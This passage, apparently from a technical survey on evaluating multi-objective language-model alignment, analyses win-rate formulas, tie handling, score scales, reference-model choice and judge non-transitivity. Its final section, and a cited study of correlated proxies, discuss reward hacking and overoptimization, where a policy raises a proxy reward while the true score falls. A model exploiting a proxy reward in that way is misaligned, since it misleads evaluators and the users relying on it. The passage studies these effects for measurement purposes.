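$$\min_g r_g(x_i,y_i) = r_h(x_i,y_i) > r_h(x_i,y_i^0) \ge \min_g r_g(x_i,y_i^0),$$

so the policy wins that prompt under A as well.

No such inequality holds between A and either B or C. In the five-prompt example, A is far above both, but it can also be below both. Suppose the reference model scores (5, 5) on two prompts, and the policy scores (4, 9) on one and (9, 4) on the other. The policy's lowest score is 4 on each prompt and the reference model's is 5, so A is 0%. B and C are both 50%, and every user with a helpfulness weight between 0.2 and 0.8 prefers the policy on both prompts. A can be higher than B and C because the opponent also chooses the weights for the reference model's response and always puts them on that response's weakest criterion,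 which helps the policy.

These inequalities are useful for reading a paper that gives only a win rate for each criterion. If $W_g$ is the win rate on criterion $g$, the policy fails to win on that criterion on a share $1 - W_g$ of prompts. Even if those failures never overlap,

$$D \ge 1 - \sum_g (1 - W_g).$$

Win rates of 90% on each of two criteria therefore put C between 80% and 90%, while win rates of 60% on each put it between 20% and 60%. The five-prompt example is at the bottom of the second range. With two criteria, a win rate of 75% on each guarantees at least 50% under every weighting. With four, the same guarantee requires 87.5% on each, so the bound soon becomes too weak to be useful as criteria are added.

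### The objection to the prompt-level minimum, and a defence

Formula A can compare the two responses to a prompt on different criteria. Suppose the reference model scores 2 for helpfulness and 8 for harmlessness, and the policy scores 9 and 3. The formula compares the policy's harmlessness score of 3 with the reference model's helpfulness score of 2 and counts a win for the policy, even though harmlessness fell from 8 to 3. This comparison also assumes that the criteria share a scale.

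Whenever the policy wins on a prompt under A, a user who cares only about the reference response's weakest criterion would agree. But the weakest criterion changes from prompt to prompt, so there may be no user with fixed weights who agrees with the overall win rate. Suppose there are three criteria, and each is the weak one on a third of the prompts. On every prompt, the reference model scores 1 on the weak criterion and 8 on the other two, while the policy scores 2 on the weak criterion and 5 on the other two. A is then 100%, but a user prefers the policy's response only if the weak criterion has more than three quarters of that user's weight. Only one criterion can have that much weight, so no user prefers the policy on more than a third of the prompts, and a user with equal weights never prefers it.

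This objection assumes that users add up weighted scores, and some may not. If a user's satisfaction with a response depends entirely on its lowest score, A counts exactly the right prompts. For example, good writing doesn't make dangerous medical advice any better. Son and colleagues justify their approach in a similar way, arguing that when objectives are critical, none should fall below a certain level. On that view, it is right to ignore a drop in harmlessness from 8 to 5 if 5 is safe enough, and to reward a rise in helpfulness from 2 to 3.

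The disagreement is therefore about whether a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. *MINT* (Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) puts the minimum at one end of a family of averages that allow less and less of this. If we score each response in the five-prompt example by the plain average of its two scores, the policy wins one prompt. With the geometric mean (the square root of the product), it wins two and ties one. With the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down further, it wins all five. An evaluator who prefers A to C is therefore making a claim about users that we can't settle from the scores.

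Even if one accepts the defence, A is an imperfect test of a floor. It rewards any rise in the lowest score, including one that starts and ends below the acceptable level, and it penalises a fall from 9 to 8 that nobody would mind. If the evaluator knows the floor, counting the responses that clear it is more direct. With a floor of 3 on both criteria, the reference model clears it on one of the five prompts and the policy on three. With a floor of 4, each clears it on one prompt, so the policy gets a perfect score on A without clearing the floor more often than the reference model.

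Tu and colleagues' evaluation shows why average scores should be reported beside A. They scored candidate responses on progress on the user's problem and on emotional quality, then trained a model for emotional-support conversations by preferring responses whose lower score was high. On 406 turns from 30 held-out conversations, the lower of the trained model's two scores beat the lower of the starting model's 79% of the time. That alone does not rule out the pattern in the five-prompt example. However, the average progress score rose from 0.53 to 0.72 and the average emotional score from 0.47 to 0.71. E is therefore +0.19, and the mean score improved under every weighting, at least by the scores a language model assigned.

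Their figures also show that the result depends on whether the minimum is taken before or after averaging. The starting model's lower criterion average was 0.47, but averaging the lower score from each turn gave 0.37. The criterion with the lower score varied between turns, and averaging each criterion separately hides that.

### Weighting scores or weighting win rates

B has a second interpretation, which helps in choosing between it and C. Someone could compute the win rate on each criterion first and apply the weights afterwards. As with scores, the lowest weighted average is then the lowest single value:

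$$\min_w \sum_g w_g W_g = \min_g W_g = B.$$

B is therefore a worst case over all weightings, provided that the weights apply to win rates and not to scores. In the five-prompt example, the weighted average of the two win rates is 60% at every weighting, but the win rate on the weighted scores can fall to 20%. The results differ because the separate win rates don't reflect the size of each win or loss, so a one-point gain on helpfulness can offset a three-point loss on harmlessness.

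Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021) combined preferences this way in *Preference learning along multiple criteria*. They used the probability that people prefer one option to another on each criterion, and tested their approach on driving policies for autonomous cars. Ideally, one policy would win at least half the time on every criterion against every alternative, so B would be at least 50% in each comparison. They note that such a policy may not exist, since one car may be the most comfortable and another the fastest. They therefore let the evaluator choose a target set of acceptable combinations of win rates. One of their examples requires at least 40% on both comfort and speed, and another requires more than 30% on each and a total of at least 90%. An evaluator of language models could do the same and accept, say, 45% on humour if harmlessness reaches 55%.

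B is the natural choice when different people are responsible for different criteria and each has a veto. A safety team, for example, wants to know how often the new responses are safer, regardless of how funny they are. B also avoids comparing a point of helpfulness with a point of harmlessness. But showing that the policy beats the reference model for users who care about both requires a C above 50%, and a B above 50% is not enough.

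### What two identical policies would score

To interpret a win rate, we need to know what it would be with no improvement. If the policy is the reference model itself, generating a new response to each prompt, then its response and the reference response are equally likely, ties aside, to have the higher minimum, the higher score on any criterion, and the higher weighted sum at any weighting. With very many prompts, A, B and C are therefore all 50%, and E is 0.

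For two identical policies, D is lower. If the criteria are independent, the fresh response has a one-in-two chance of winning on each, so with $G$ criteria D is $1/2^G$, or 25% for two criteria, 12.5% for three and about 0.1% for ten. Real criteria are seldom independent. With two criteria, D for identical policies is half the share of response pairs on which the criteria agree. If they agree on only 30% of pairs, that D is 15%. A D of 20% would then be a sign of improvement, though it looks low beside an ordinary win rate.

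The simplest remedy is to report D alongside the share of prompts on which the reference model's response is better on every criterion. The two shares are equal for identical policies, regardless of how the criteria are related. In the five-prompt example, they are 20% and 0%.

### Ties

Under the strict inequality, ties lower A for two identical policies from 50% to $(1-t)/2$, where $t$ is the share of prompts that are tied. Ties are rare when reward models give finely graded scores, but common when a judge gives whole-number scores, especially when comparing the responses' minimum scores. Suppose a judge scores each criterion from 1 to 5, with every score equally likely and the criteria independent. Two responses tie on a single criterion 20% of the time. Their minimums tie 26% of the time with two criteria and 52% of the time with five, because most responses then score 1 on at least one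 criterion. With five criteria, A for two identical policies would therefore be 24%.

Tu and colleagues ran into this problem when choosing training examples, and used the sum of the scores to break ties in the minimum. An evaluator can do the same or count each tie as half a win. Either rule restores the 50% benchmark, but using the sum weights all criteria equally on the tied prompts.

For B, the tie rule can change which criterion is worst as well as the value. *MGDA-Decoupled* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) used GPT-4o to compare its models' responses with the highest-rated response to each prompt in the UltraFeedback dataset, and reported wins, ties and losses on each of four criteria. The last three columns here are calculated from its figures for Gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, trained with the paper's own method.

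| Criterion | Win / tie / loss (%) | Ties as losses | Ties as half wins | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | 51.8 / 3.0 / 45.2 | 51.8 | 53.3 | 53.4 |
| Honesty | 29.2 / 47.2 / 23.6 | 29.2 | 52.8 | 55.3 |
| Helpfulness | 56.5 / 6.3 / 37.1 | 56.5 | 59.7 | 60.4 |
| Truthfulness | 51.1 / 10.0 / 38.9 | 51.1 | 56.1 | 56.8 |
| Lowest (B) | | 29.2 | 52.8 | 53.4 |

If ties count as losses, the model seems to do very badly on honesty, although it wins there more often than it loses. Vári-Kakas and colleagues explain the many ties by noting that honesty is close to a yes-or-no matter and that many creative prompts contain no factual claims to check. If the evaluator drops ties, honesty is no longer the worst criterion. The paper avoids part of the problem by reporting the net win rate, wins minus losses, which ranks the criteria in the same order as counting each tie as half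 a win. For this reason, counting ties as half wins is usually the best rule for B, and the tie rate should appear beside the result.

D needs its own rule for ties. Under the strict rule, a response that is better on helpfulness and tied on honesty is not a win, so D could not exceed 53% in a comparison with this many honesty ties. An evaluator may prefer to count a response as a win if it is worse on no criterion and better on at least one. This definition is sensible, but the inequalities above can then fail. For example, a change from (2, 5) to (2, 6) would count towards D but not towards A, because the minimums tie.

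### Computing the worst-weighting win rate

With two criteria, C has an exact solution that takes a few lines of code. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the differences on a prompt, and let $w$ be the weight on the first criterion. If the differences have the same sign, the winner never changes. If they have opposite signs, the winner changes at

$$w^* = \frac{d_2}{d_2 - d_1}.$$

For prompt 1 in the example this is $-3/(-3-1) = 3/4$. The evaluator computes $w^*$ for every prompt on which the criteria disagree, sorts the values, and counts the wins once in each resulting interval. A test set of 1,000 prompts gives at most 1,001 intervals. The evaluator must also check both ends of the range, because a tie on one criterion decides the prompt there.

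Exact ties at the crossing points can make the worst-case win rate misleadingly low. If one of two prompts is a win only above $w = 1/2$ and the other only below it, the win rate is 50% except at $w = 1/2$, where both prompts tie and the strict rule gives 0%. Counting each tie as half a win gives 50% there too.

With more criteria, each prompt cuts the set of weightings along a line or a plane, and the number of pieces grows quickly. For 1,000 prompts, there can be about 500,000 pieces with three criteria and more than 40 billion with five. It is then practical to start with a grid or a large random sample of weightings and make small adjustments around the worst ones found. This search can only overstate C, because it may miss the worst weighting. Since D is a lower bound on C, the error is at most the difference between the search result and D. If the search finds 58% and D is 55%, the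 error is at most 3 percentage points, so there is little reason to continue.

An integer-programming solver can often settle the matter exactly. It looks for the weighting with the fewest wins by solving

$$\min_{w \in W,\; z_i \in \{0,1\}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_i z_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_g w_g\, d_{ig} \le M z_i \;\text{ for every } i,$$

where $M$ is at least as large as the largest difference in the data. A prompt with a positive weighted difference forces $z_i = 1$, so the sum counts the wins. Floors, caps and rankings of the criteria enter as ordinary linear constraints on $w$.

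For a policy that takes the weights as input, the evaluator needs the grid described in the previous section, with a win rate at each weighting. Lee and colleagues report the lowest weighted score over the grid, which is similar to C but is a minimum of mean scores rather than win rates. D is no longer a lower bound, because the policy's response to a prompt can change with the weights.

A worst-case win rate is more informative when reported with the weight that produces it and the range of weights where the win rate is below 50%. In the five-prompt example, that range covers half of all possible weights. If it had covered only weights between 0.42 and 0.48, a grid in steps of 0.1 would have missed it, and few users might have noticed.

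### Relatives of these formulas in published evaluations

In an early example, *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) used groups of users instead of criteria. They trained a separate reward model for each group, then tuned the policy for whichever group it served worst. For comparison, they trained single reward models on data from two groups in varying proportions. GPT-4 simulated the users and also judged each policy's responses against those of the base model, Tulu2-7B, on 50 prompts.

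| Training | Win rate, majority group | Win rate, minority group |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, 2:1 mix | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Single reward, 6:1 mix | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| Single reward, 10:1 mix | 55.1% | 45.1% |

The lower of the two win rates is 57.5% for MaxMin-RLHF and 45.1% for the single reward model trained on the 10:1 mix. With the single reward model, the minority group preferred the base model slightly more often, but the average of 50.1% would suggest that the policy was about as good as the base model for everyone. There were only 50 prompts, though, so each is worth two percentage points, and the rise from 44% to 48% as the minority shrinks is probably noise. Figures such as 57.8% can't come from a whole number of wins out of 50, which suggests that Chakraborty and colleagues dropped ties or judged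 some pairs more than once.

This lowest win rate resembles both B and C. As in C, each set of preferences stays fixed across all prompts, but there are only two groups to check. B is the special case in which every group cares about exactly one criterion. If an evaluator has good data on real groups of users, a minimum over those groups is easier to defend than a minimum over every conceivable weighting, but it doesn't protect groups missing from the data.

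A more recent example reports a relative of E. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, compared ways of choosing which response pairs to label when labels are expensive. OGC-DPO, their own method, chooses the pair and the criterion together. They evaluated each trained policy by its average reward over all criteria, by its "worst-objective reward", and by how often GPT-4o preferred its responses to those of the initial policy. These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness:

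| Selection method | Average reward | Worst-objective reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OGC-DPO | 8.71 | 7.66 | 76.4% |
| Random choice | 8.27 | 3.79 | 66.5% |
| APO (picks uncertain pairs) | 7.87 | 5.30 | 61.0% |
| ActiveDPO (picks varied pairs) | 5.46 | 1.34 | 53.7% |

OGC-DPO leads in every column, but the order of random choice and APO depends on the measure. Random choice has the higher average and the higher win rate, while APO scores about 1.5 points higher on its weakest criterion than random choice does on its own weakest. Reporting only an overall win rate would hide this difference.

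The worst-objective reward is the lowest of the policy's mean scores, whereas E is the lowest change from the reference model. The worst-objective reward can rise even when E is negative. For example, replacing policy P from the previous section with Q raises the lowest mean score from 4 to 5, but E is −2 because helpfulness falls from 8 to 6. Evaluators can use the worst-objective reward to check that the final system is adequate on every criterion, but they need E, or at least the change on each criterion, to show that nothing has become worse.

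Vu and colleagues also plotted those changes for a larger model, Qwen3.5-9B. On the same dataset, APO made the model more harmless but less helpful, so E was negative, yet GPT-4o still preferred the trained model's responses to the initial policy's 55.4% of the time. GPT-4o and the reward models may disagree about quality, but E and the win rate could conflict even with a single judge. A policy that gains one point on four prompts and loses ten on a fifth has a win rate of 80% and a mean margin of −1.2. E is the better guide when a few large losses matter more than many small gains, as they often do for safety.

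C over the plausible set is the right formula for claiming that a policy beats its reference model under every plausible weighting, and its value should exceed 50%. Adding B and D takes almost no extra effort. When their values are close, the search for C is also unnecessary.

| What the evaluator wants to know | Formula | Value for two identical policies, no ties |
|---|---|---|
| How often is the weakest side of the response better than the weakest side of the reference response? | A, prompt-level minimum | 50% |
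| How often does the policy win on its worst criterion, taken alone? | B, worst criterion | 50% |
| How often does it win for the least favourable user, with fixed weights across all prompts? | C, worst weighting | 50% |
| How often is its response better on everything, so that the weights don't matter? | D, all criteria | $1/2^G$ if the criteria are independent |
| How much has the average score changed on the criterion that fared worst? | E, worst mean margin | 0 |

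## Putting scores on a common scale and choosing the reference model

Formula A, the prompt-level minimum win rate, compares two responses by their lowest scores. To find a response's lowest score, the evaluator must know whether a 4 for helpfulness is worse than a 5 for harmlessness. If the scores come from separately trained reward models, the training does not put them on a common scale.

### Adding 10 to every harmlessness score

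The table repeats the five prompts from the previous section, with harmlessness 10 points higher for both models.

| Prompt | Reference | Policy | Lowest score, original | Lowest score, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 18) | (3, 15) | 2 → 3 | 2 → 3 |
| 2 | (8, 12) | (5, 13) | 2 → 3 | 8 → 5 |
| 3 | (1, 16) | (2, 13) | 1 → 2 | 1 → 2 |
| 4 | (7, 11) | (4, 12) | 1 → 2 | 7 → 4 |
| 5 | (4, 14) | (5, 15) | 4 → 5 | 4 → 5 |

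Helpfulness is now the lowest score in all ten responses, so formula A equals the helpfulness win rate and falls from 100% to 60%. A shift of 3 would have had the same effect. B (worst criterion) stays at 60%, C (worst weighting) and D (all criteria) stay at 20%, and E (worst mean margin) stays at −0.6. These four formulas use only differences between two scores on the same criterion, so the added 10 cancels out.

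This can easily happen, because Bradley–Terry training leaves a reward model's zero point arbitrary. Two harmlessness reward models could therefore fit the same data equally well, yet one could put A at 100% and the other at 60%. If the zero point differs between prompts, no single correction for the whole test set will fix A.

### Which changes of scale each formula survives

B and D depend only on which response scores higher on each criterion, so they don't change under any increasing transformation of the scores, even a different one for each criterion. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, rely on the same property when they measure a reward model's accuracy by how often it orders two responses correctly. They also ask whether a true numerical reward exists if people only ever supply comparisons. If it doesn't, C and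 E are hard to justify, because both use the sizes of the differences between scores. The Bradley–Terry model provides these sizes, but only if one accepts its assumptions about how people choose.

C survives a change of units. If we multiply harmlessness by 10 in the original table, the policy wins three prompts when the helpfulness weight is below 10/13, one when it is between 10/13 and 30/31, and three when it is higher. The minimum is still 20%, but it occurs at different weights. In general, multiplying each criterion $g$ by a positive number $a_g$ has the same effect as keeping the old scores and changing the weights to

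$$w'_g = \frac{a_g w_g}{\sum_h a_h w_h}.$$

Every weighting remains reachable after the multiplication, so the minimum over all weightings stays the same, but the minimum over a restricted set can change. With a floor of 0.3 on each weight, C's minimum is 20% on the original scores and 60% after the multiplication. A floor or cap on the weights therefore has no definite meaning until the evaluator fixes the units of the scores.

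Nonlinear transformations can change both C and E. Taking the natural logarithm of every score in the original table raises C from 20% to 40% and E from −0.6 to +0.03, but leaves A, B and D unchanged. On the logarithmic scale, a rise from 1 to 2 outweighs a fall from 8 to 5, which only some users would agree with.

| Formula | Changes of scale that leave the result alone |
|---|---|
| A | An increasing transformation, but only the same one for every criterion |
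| B and D | Any increasing transformation of each criterion |
| C, all weightings | A shift and a positive rescaling of each criterion |
| C, restricted weightings | A shift of each criterion, and one positive rescaling common to all |
| E | A shift of each criterion (rescaling a criterion can change E's size but not its sign) |

An evaluator who reports B, D and C over all weightings therefore doesn't need to normalize the scores, but one who reports A, or C with floors and caps, has to choose a scale and justify it.

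### Ways to put the criteria on one scale

The most common method subtracts the mean of the reference model's scores on each criterion and divides by their standard deviation:

$$\tilde r_g(x,y) = \frac{r_g(x,y) - \mu_g}{\sigma_g}.$$

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train agents on a proxy reward that only partly tracks a hidden true reward. They scale the proxy to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the behaviour of a reference policy. They also fix the mean and standard deviation of the true reward, and observe that these constants do not affect which policy is best. This is correct for a single reward, but with several criteria the standard deviations matter, because dividing a score by its standard deviation changes its weight. If helpfulness has a standard deviation of 2 and harmlessness one of 0.5, equal weights on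 the normalized scores are the same as a weight of 0.2 on the original helpfulness score and 0.8 on the original harmlessness score.

In the five-prompt example, this normalization gives an A of 100% whether or not someone has added 10 to the harmlessness scores, so it removes the arbitrary zero point. But it treats the average reference response as equally good on every criterion, even if the reference model is excellent at one and poor at another. It also exaggerates small differences on a criterion where the reference model's scores hardly vary. Suppose its harmlessness scores average 0.98 with a standard deviation of 0.01. A response that scores 0.95 then gets −3, which is worse than the −2 given to a response whose helpfulness is two standard deviations below average, although users might never notice a difference of 0.03 in harmlessness.

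The means and standard deviations should come from the reference model and stay fixed for every policy. If the evaluator normalized each policy by its own mean, every policy would average zero and the scores would not show any improvement. Fixed constants still describe only the kind of response the reference model gives. Liu and colleagues face a similar limit because their assumptions do not constrain the true reward in situations the reference policy never reaches, where it could be arbitrarily bad.

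Quantiles avoid some of these problems. The evaluator draws, for example, 100 reference responses to each prompt and replaces a score with the share of them that it beats. A response that is more helpful than 90 of the 100 gets 0.9 for helpfulness. Because quantiles depend only on order, A computed from them does not change under any increasing transformation of each criterion. Comparing within each prompt also removes constants that differ between prompts. The average quantile on a criterion is easy to interpret because it equals the policy's win rate on that criterion, apart from ties.

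Quantiles require 100 times as many reference responses and make a different assumption, that being in the top tenth for helpfulness is as good as being in the top tenth for harmlessness. When a prompt asks for a soup recipe, almost every response is harmless, so a low harmlessness quantile may not reflect a meaningful difference. Quantiles also stop rising once a response beats all 100 reference responses, so they can't distinguish between two policies that are both far better than the reference model.

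A rubric gives each grade a written description, such as "3: answers the question but omits something the user needs", so its grades don't depend on a reference model. They are comparable across criteria only if whoever wrote the rubric made a 3 for helpfulness about as acceptable as a 3 for harmlessness, and the judge applies both descriptions as written. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues warn in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) that absolute grades may separate similar models poorly and can shift when the judge or its prompt changes. Coarse grades also produce many ties.

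People can instead set the scale on an existing reward model by reading responses with various scores and marking the score $t_g$ at which a response becomes acceptable and the score $u_g$ at which it becomes clearly good. The rescaled score $(r_g - t_g)/(u_g - t_g)$ is then 0 at the first threshold and 1 at the second on every criterion. This suits A better than the other scales, because the main argument for A is that no criterion should fall below an acceptable level. The rescaling assumes that a given score means the same quality on every prompt, which Bradley–Terry training does not ensure. The evaluator can check this by testing whether people place $t_g$ at about the same score for medical questions as for coding questions.

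Whatever the scale, a report of A should state how often each criterion is the lowest, separately for the policy and the reference model. In the original five-prompt table, each criterion is lowest on two prompts and they tie on one, for both models. After the shift, helpfulness is lowest on all five. If one criterion is the lowest for both responses on 95% of prompts, A can differ from that criterion's own win rate by at most five percentage points, and reporting that win rate would be clearer. It also helps to recompute A after shifting one criterion by half a standard deviation, because a large change would mean that A mostly reflects the choice of scale.

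### Which reference model to use

The right reference model depends on the decision. An evaluator needs the pre-alignment model to find out whether the tuning worked, while a team deciding whether to ship needs the current production model. A strong outside model is useful for comparing the aligned model with what users could get elsewhere.

A weak reference model raises every win rate and can hide a loss on one criterion. Suppose that on every prompt the model before alignment scores (2, 2) for helpfulness and harmlessness, the production model scores (5, 5) and the new policy scores (7, 4). Against the model before alignment, the new policy gets 100% on A to D and +2 on E. Against the production model, it gets 0% on A to D and −1 on E, because harmlessness falls from 5 to 4. Both sets of figures are correct, but someone who saw only the first might replace the production model with a less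 safe one.

A weak reference also makes good policies hard to tell apart. Under Bradley–Terry, two policies whose scores are 3 and 2.5 points above the reference beat it 95% and 92% of the time. Against a reference 2.5 points stronger, they win 62% and 50% of the time.

A very strong reference model causes the same problem as a very weak one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested 22 models as the reference on Arena-Hard-v2.0, a set of 750 difficult prompts, and checked each resulting ranking against one based on comparisons of every pair. The best and worst models made the poorest references. The strongest, OpenAI's o3, beat all the other models on about 500 of the prompts, so those prompts gave no information about how the other models compare with each other. On average, two models had different results against the reference on 45% of prompts when the reference was o3, and on 61% when it was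 the weaker o3 Mini.

The choice of reference model changed the rankings about as much as the choice of judge. When every pair of models was compared, the rank correlation with human preferences ranged from 0.33 to 0.51 across five judges. For a fixed judge, the correlation differed by 0.18 to 0.31 between the best and worst reference. Even the best of these correlations are modest, so a better reference can't make up for a poor judge.

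Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend choosing a reference from the middle of the group when ranking many models, and comparing every pair when there are three or fewer. When there is a natural baseline, such as the production model, they still advise using it as the reference, but drawing no conclusions about pairs that don't include it. If two candidate policies both beat production, a team should therefore compare them directly before picking one.

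### When comparisons go round in circles

Ranking models by their win rates against one reference assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* with 20 models and the AlpacaEval prompts, using each model in turn as the reference. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all 20 rankings. Swaps between nearly equal models probably explain part of that, but the win rates are also inconsistent with each other. GPT-4-Turbo, as judge, rated itself level with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo should then have beaten Claude 3 Opus at the same rate, but it won 72% of the time.

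On individual prompts, GPT-4-Turbo produced outright cycles in 4% to 8% of cases, depending on the three models it compared, and most often when those models were about equally good. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo did so in 21% to 23% of cases. Many of the cycles were due to the order in which the judge saw the responses, and having GPT-4-Turbo judge each pair in both orders reduced them. Some cycles remained even where the order made no difference. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge may apply different hidden criteria to different pairs. If so, asking for a verdict on one criterion at a time might help. Letting the judge declare ties, or reason step by step before answering, increased the number of cycles.

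Work from 2026 finds the same problem with other judges, at widely varying rates. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports violations of transitivity in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) found only 0.8% to 4.1% for four judges of news summaries. Most documents produced no violations, and the few that produced many typically had summaries that differed only subtly in quality. Weaker judges generally do worse, according to the literature review in *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026). Harmlessness may be a particularly difficult criterion. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), models compared descriptions of moral violations, and their choices often fitted no consistent order from bad to worse.

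Even a perfectly consistent judge can produce cycles in win rates. These invented scores for three models are all on one criterion:

| Prompt | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

X beats Y on two of the three prompts, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two. A company could replace Z with Y, then Y with X, then X with Z, announce a 67% win rate each time, and end up with the model it started with. Using a reward model as the judge does not prevent this, because the cycle comes from counting wins across prompts. Mean scores cannot cycle. All three models average 2, and if the mean on every criterion rises at each release, it has also risen overall. A team that updates its reference with every release should also report E and keep an older model as a second, fixed reference.

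To rank many models, Xu and colleagues compare every pair and fit one Bradley–Terry score per model to all the results. This raised the rank correlation with human preferences slightly, from 95.0% to 96.4%, but required many more comparisons.

### Best-of-K against a model other than its own reference

Theory about win rates usually assumes that the policy's opponent is the model it started from. Sriraman and Block extend their analysis of best-of-K to an arbitrary opponent $q$. For a single prompt, they compare best-of-K with any target policy $\pi^*$ and bound how much lower its win rate against $q$ can be:

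$$R_q(\pi^*) - R_q(\text{best-of-}K) \;\lesssim\; L\,K\,\varepsilon \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} \;+\; \Delta_M(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad M = \frac{K}{\log(1/\varepsilon)}.$$

Here $R_q$ is the true win rate against the opponent $q$, counting ties as half wins, and $\varepsilon$ is the share of pairs of reference responses that the reward model puts in the wrong order. The opponent gives no response more than $L$ times its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The last term, $\Delta_M$, measures how much of the target policy's probability exceeds $M$ times the reference model's. The symbol $\lesssim$ omits a constant factor.

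The first term comes from selecting aggressively with a flawed reward model, so it grows with K. The second comes from drawing too few responses to find the kind that the target policy would give, and it shrinks as K grows. A well-chosen K balances them. When $q$ is the reference model itself, $L$ is 1, and Sriraman and Block prove that no other way of choosing among sampled responses can improve on this guarantee by more than a logarithmic factor.

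A different opponent multiplies the first term by $L$, which can be very large. If an outside model gives each of a response's 200 tokens just 5% more probability than the reference model does, the ratio for the whole response is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000. With K = 16 and a reward model that misorders only one pair in 1,000, the first term is 0.11 when $L = 1$ and exceeds 1 when $L = 10$. Two win rates can't differ by more than 1, so at $L = 10$ the bound guarantees nothing, ignoring the hidden constant. Sriraman and Block criticize a similar limit on probability ratios in earlier work as implausible for long responses, and they leave open whether their own limit on $q$ is necessary. The theorem therefore supports comparisons with opponents close to the starting model but gives little assurance about a strong outside model, even though Sriraman and Block mention comparisons with GPT-4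 as a motivation.

Another variant picks at random from the top $1/M$ of the $K$ responses, where the developer chooses $M$. With $M$ fixed, drawing more responses doesn't make the selection stricter. The remaining error from drawing a finite number is about $1/K$ against the reference model but $\sqrt{M/K}$ against a general opponent. For $M = 10$ and $K = 1{,}000$, that is 0.001 and 0.1. The bound for a general opponent is looser because the opponent's responses might all score close to the cutoff, where a tiny error in the cutoff would reverse many comparisons.

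All of this concerns a single reward. It can apply to the weighted score at one fixed weighting, but it does not show that a single K is right for every weighting.

### What to report beside the win rate

KL divergence measures how far a policy moved from the reference model to reach its win rate. Son and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare several methods on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. A model trained by reinforcement learning on the equally weighted sum reached an A of 54.6% at a divergence of 336. Another, fine-tuned on responses from their own decoding method, reached 57.9% at a divergence of 8.5. Judged by win rates alone, the two models would seem to differ only slightly. When the divergence is very large, the policy's responses may no longer resemble the ones used to train the reward models or to compute the normalization means and standard deviations. When the reference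 is an outside model whose probabilities are unavailable, the evaluator can still report the policy's divergence from its own starting point.

Many judges favour longer responses. When Xu and colleagues adjusted AlpacaEval's win rates for length, the rank correlation with human preferences rose from 81.4% to 95.0%, a far larger gain than they got from comparing every pair. However, their human ranking was also adjusted for style, which may favour the length adjustment. At a minimum, an evaluation should give the average length of both models' responses, and the win rate on pairs of similar length if there are enough of them.

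Decoding settings are also part of the policy. Son and colleagues generate a response in blocks, choosing each block from K candidates. On the helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, their win rate fell as the block size grew from 16 tokens to 256. They also capped responses at 256 tokens in that experiment. A cap can affect the criteria unequally, since it may cut off a long helpful answer but not a short refusal.

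If the policy's response is the best of 16 and the reference model gives only one, the win rate includes the benefit of 16 attempts. Running best-of-16 on the reference model too, with the same reward model choosing the response, shows how much of the gain comes from selection. Temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, can also affect the win rate, because a model that always chooses its most likely next token may beat a more randomly sampled copy of itself. The simplest check is to compare the reference model under the policy's settings with the reference model under its usual ones. Any difference from a 50% win rate, beyond chance, then comes from the settings.

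## What goes wrong when one reward model is the only judge

All five formulas take the scores as given. If one reward model supplies those scores, its errors directly affect the win rate, and taking a minimum over criteria or weightings does not remove them. Random errors do limited damage, but errors that favour the policy over the reference model are serious and can arise in several ways.

### Judging with the reward model that shaped the policy

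When a reward model picks the best of K responses and then judges its own choice, the win rate is K/(K+1) by construction, as in the best-of-64 example earlier. Formula A, the prompt-level minimum win rate, also equals K/(K+1) if the developer keeps the response whose lowest score is highest. With K = 16, even a reward model that assigns scores at random would produce a 94% win rate, while a judge independent of those scores would produce 50%.

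Real reward models carry some information, so part of the gain is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, developed a way to measure how much. Because human labels are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold reward model, in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They used 90% of those labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimized a language model against a proxy while tracking the gold score. Overoptimization occurred when the gold score, after rising at first, fell while the proxy score kept rising.

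With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}K}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty. For best-of-K, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ (invented values), the score peaks at 1.0 when K is about 150 and falls to 0.66 at K = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-K formula using data up to K = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results when they then tested it at K = 60,000.

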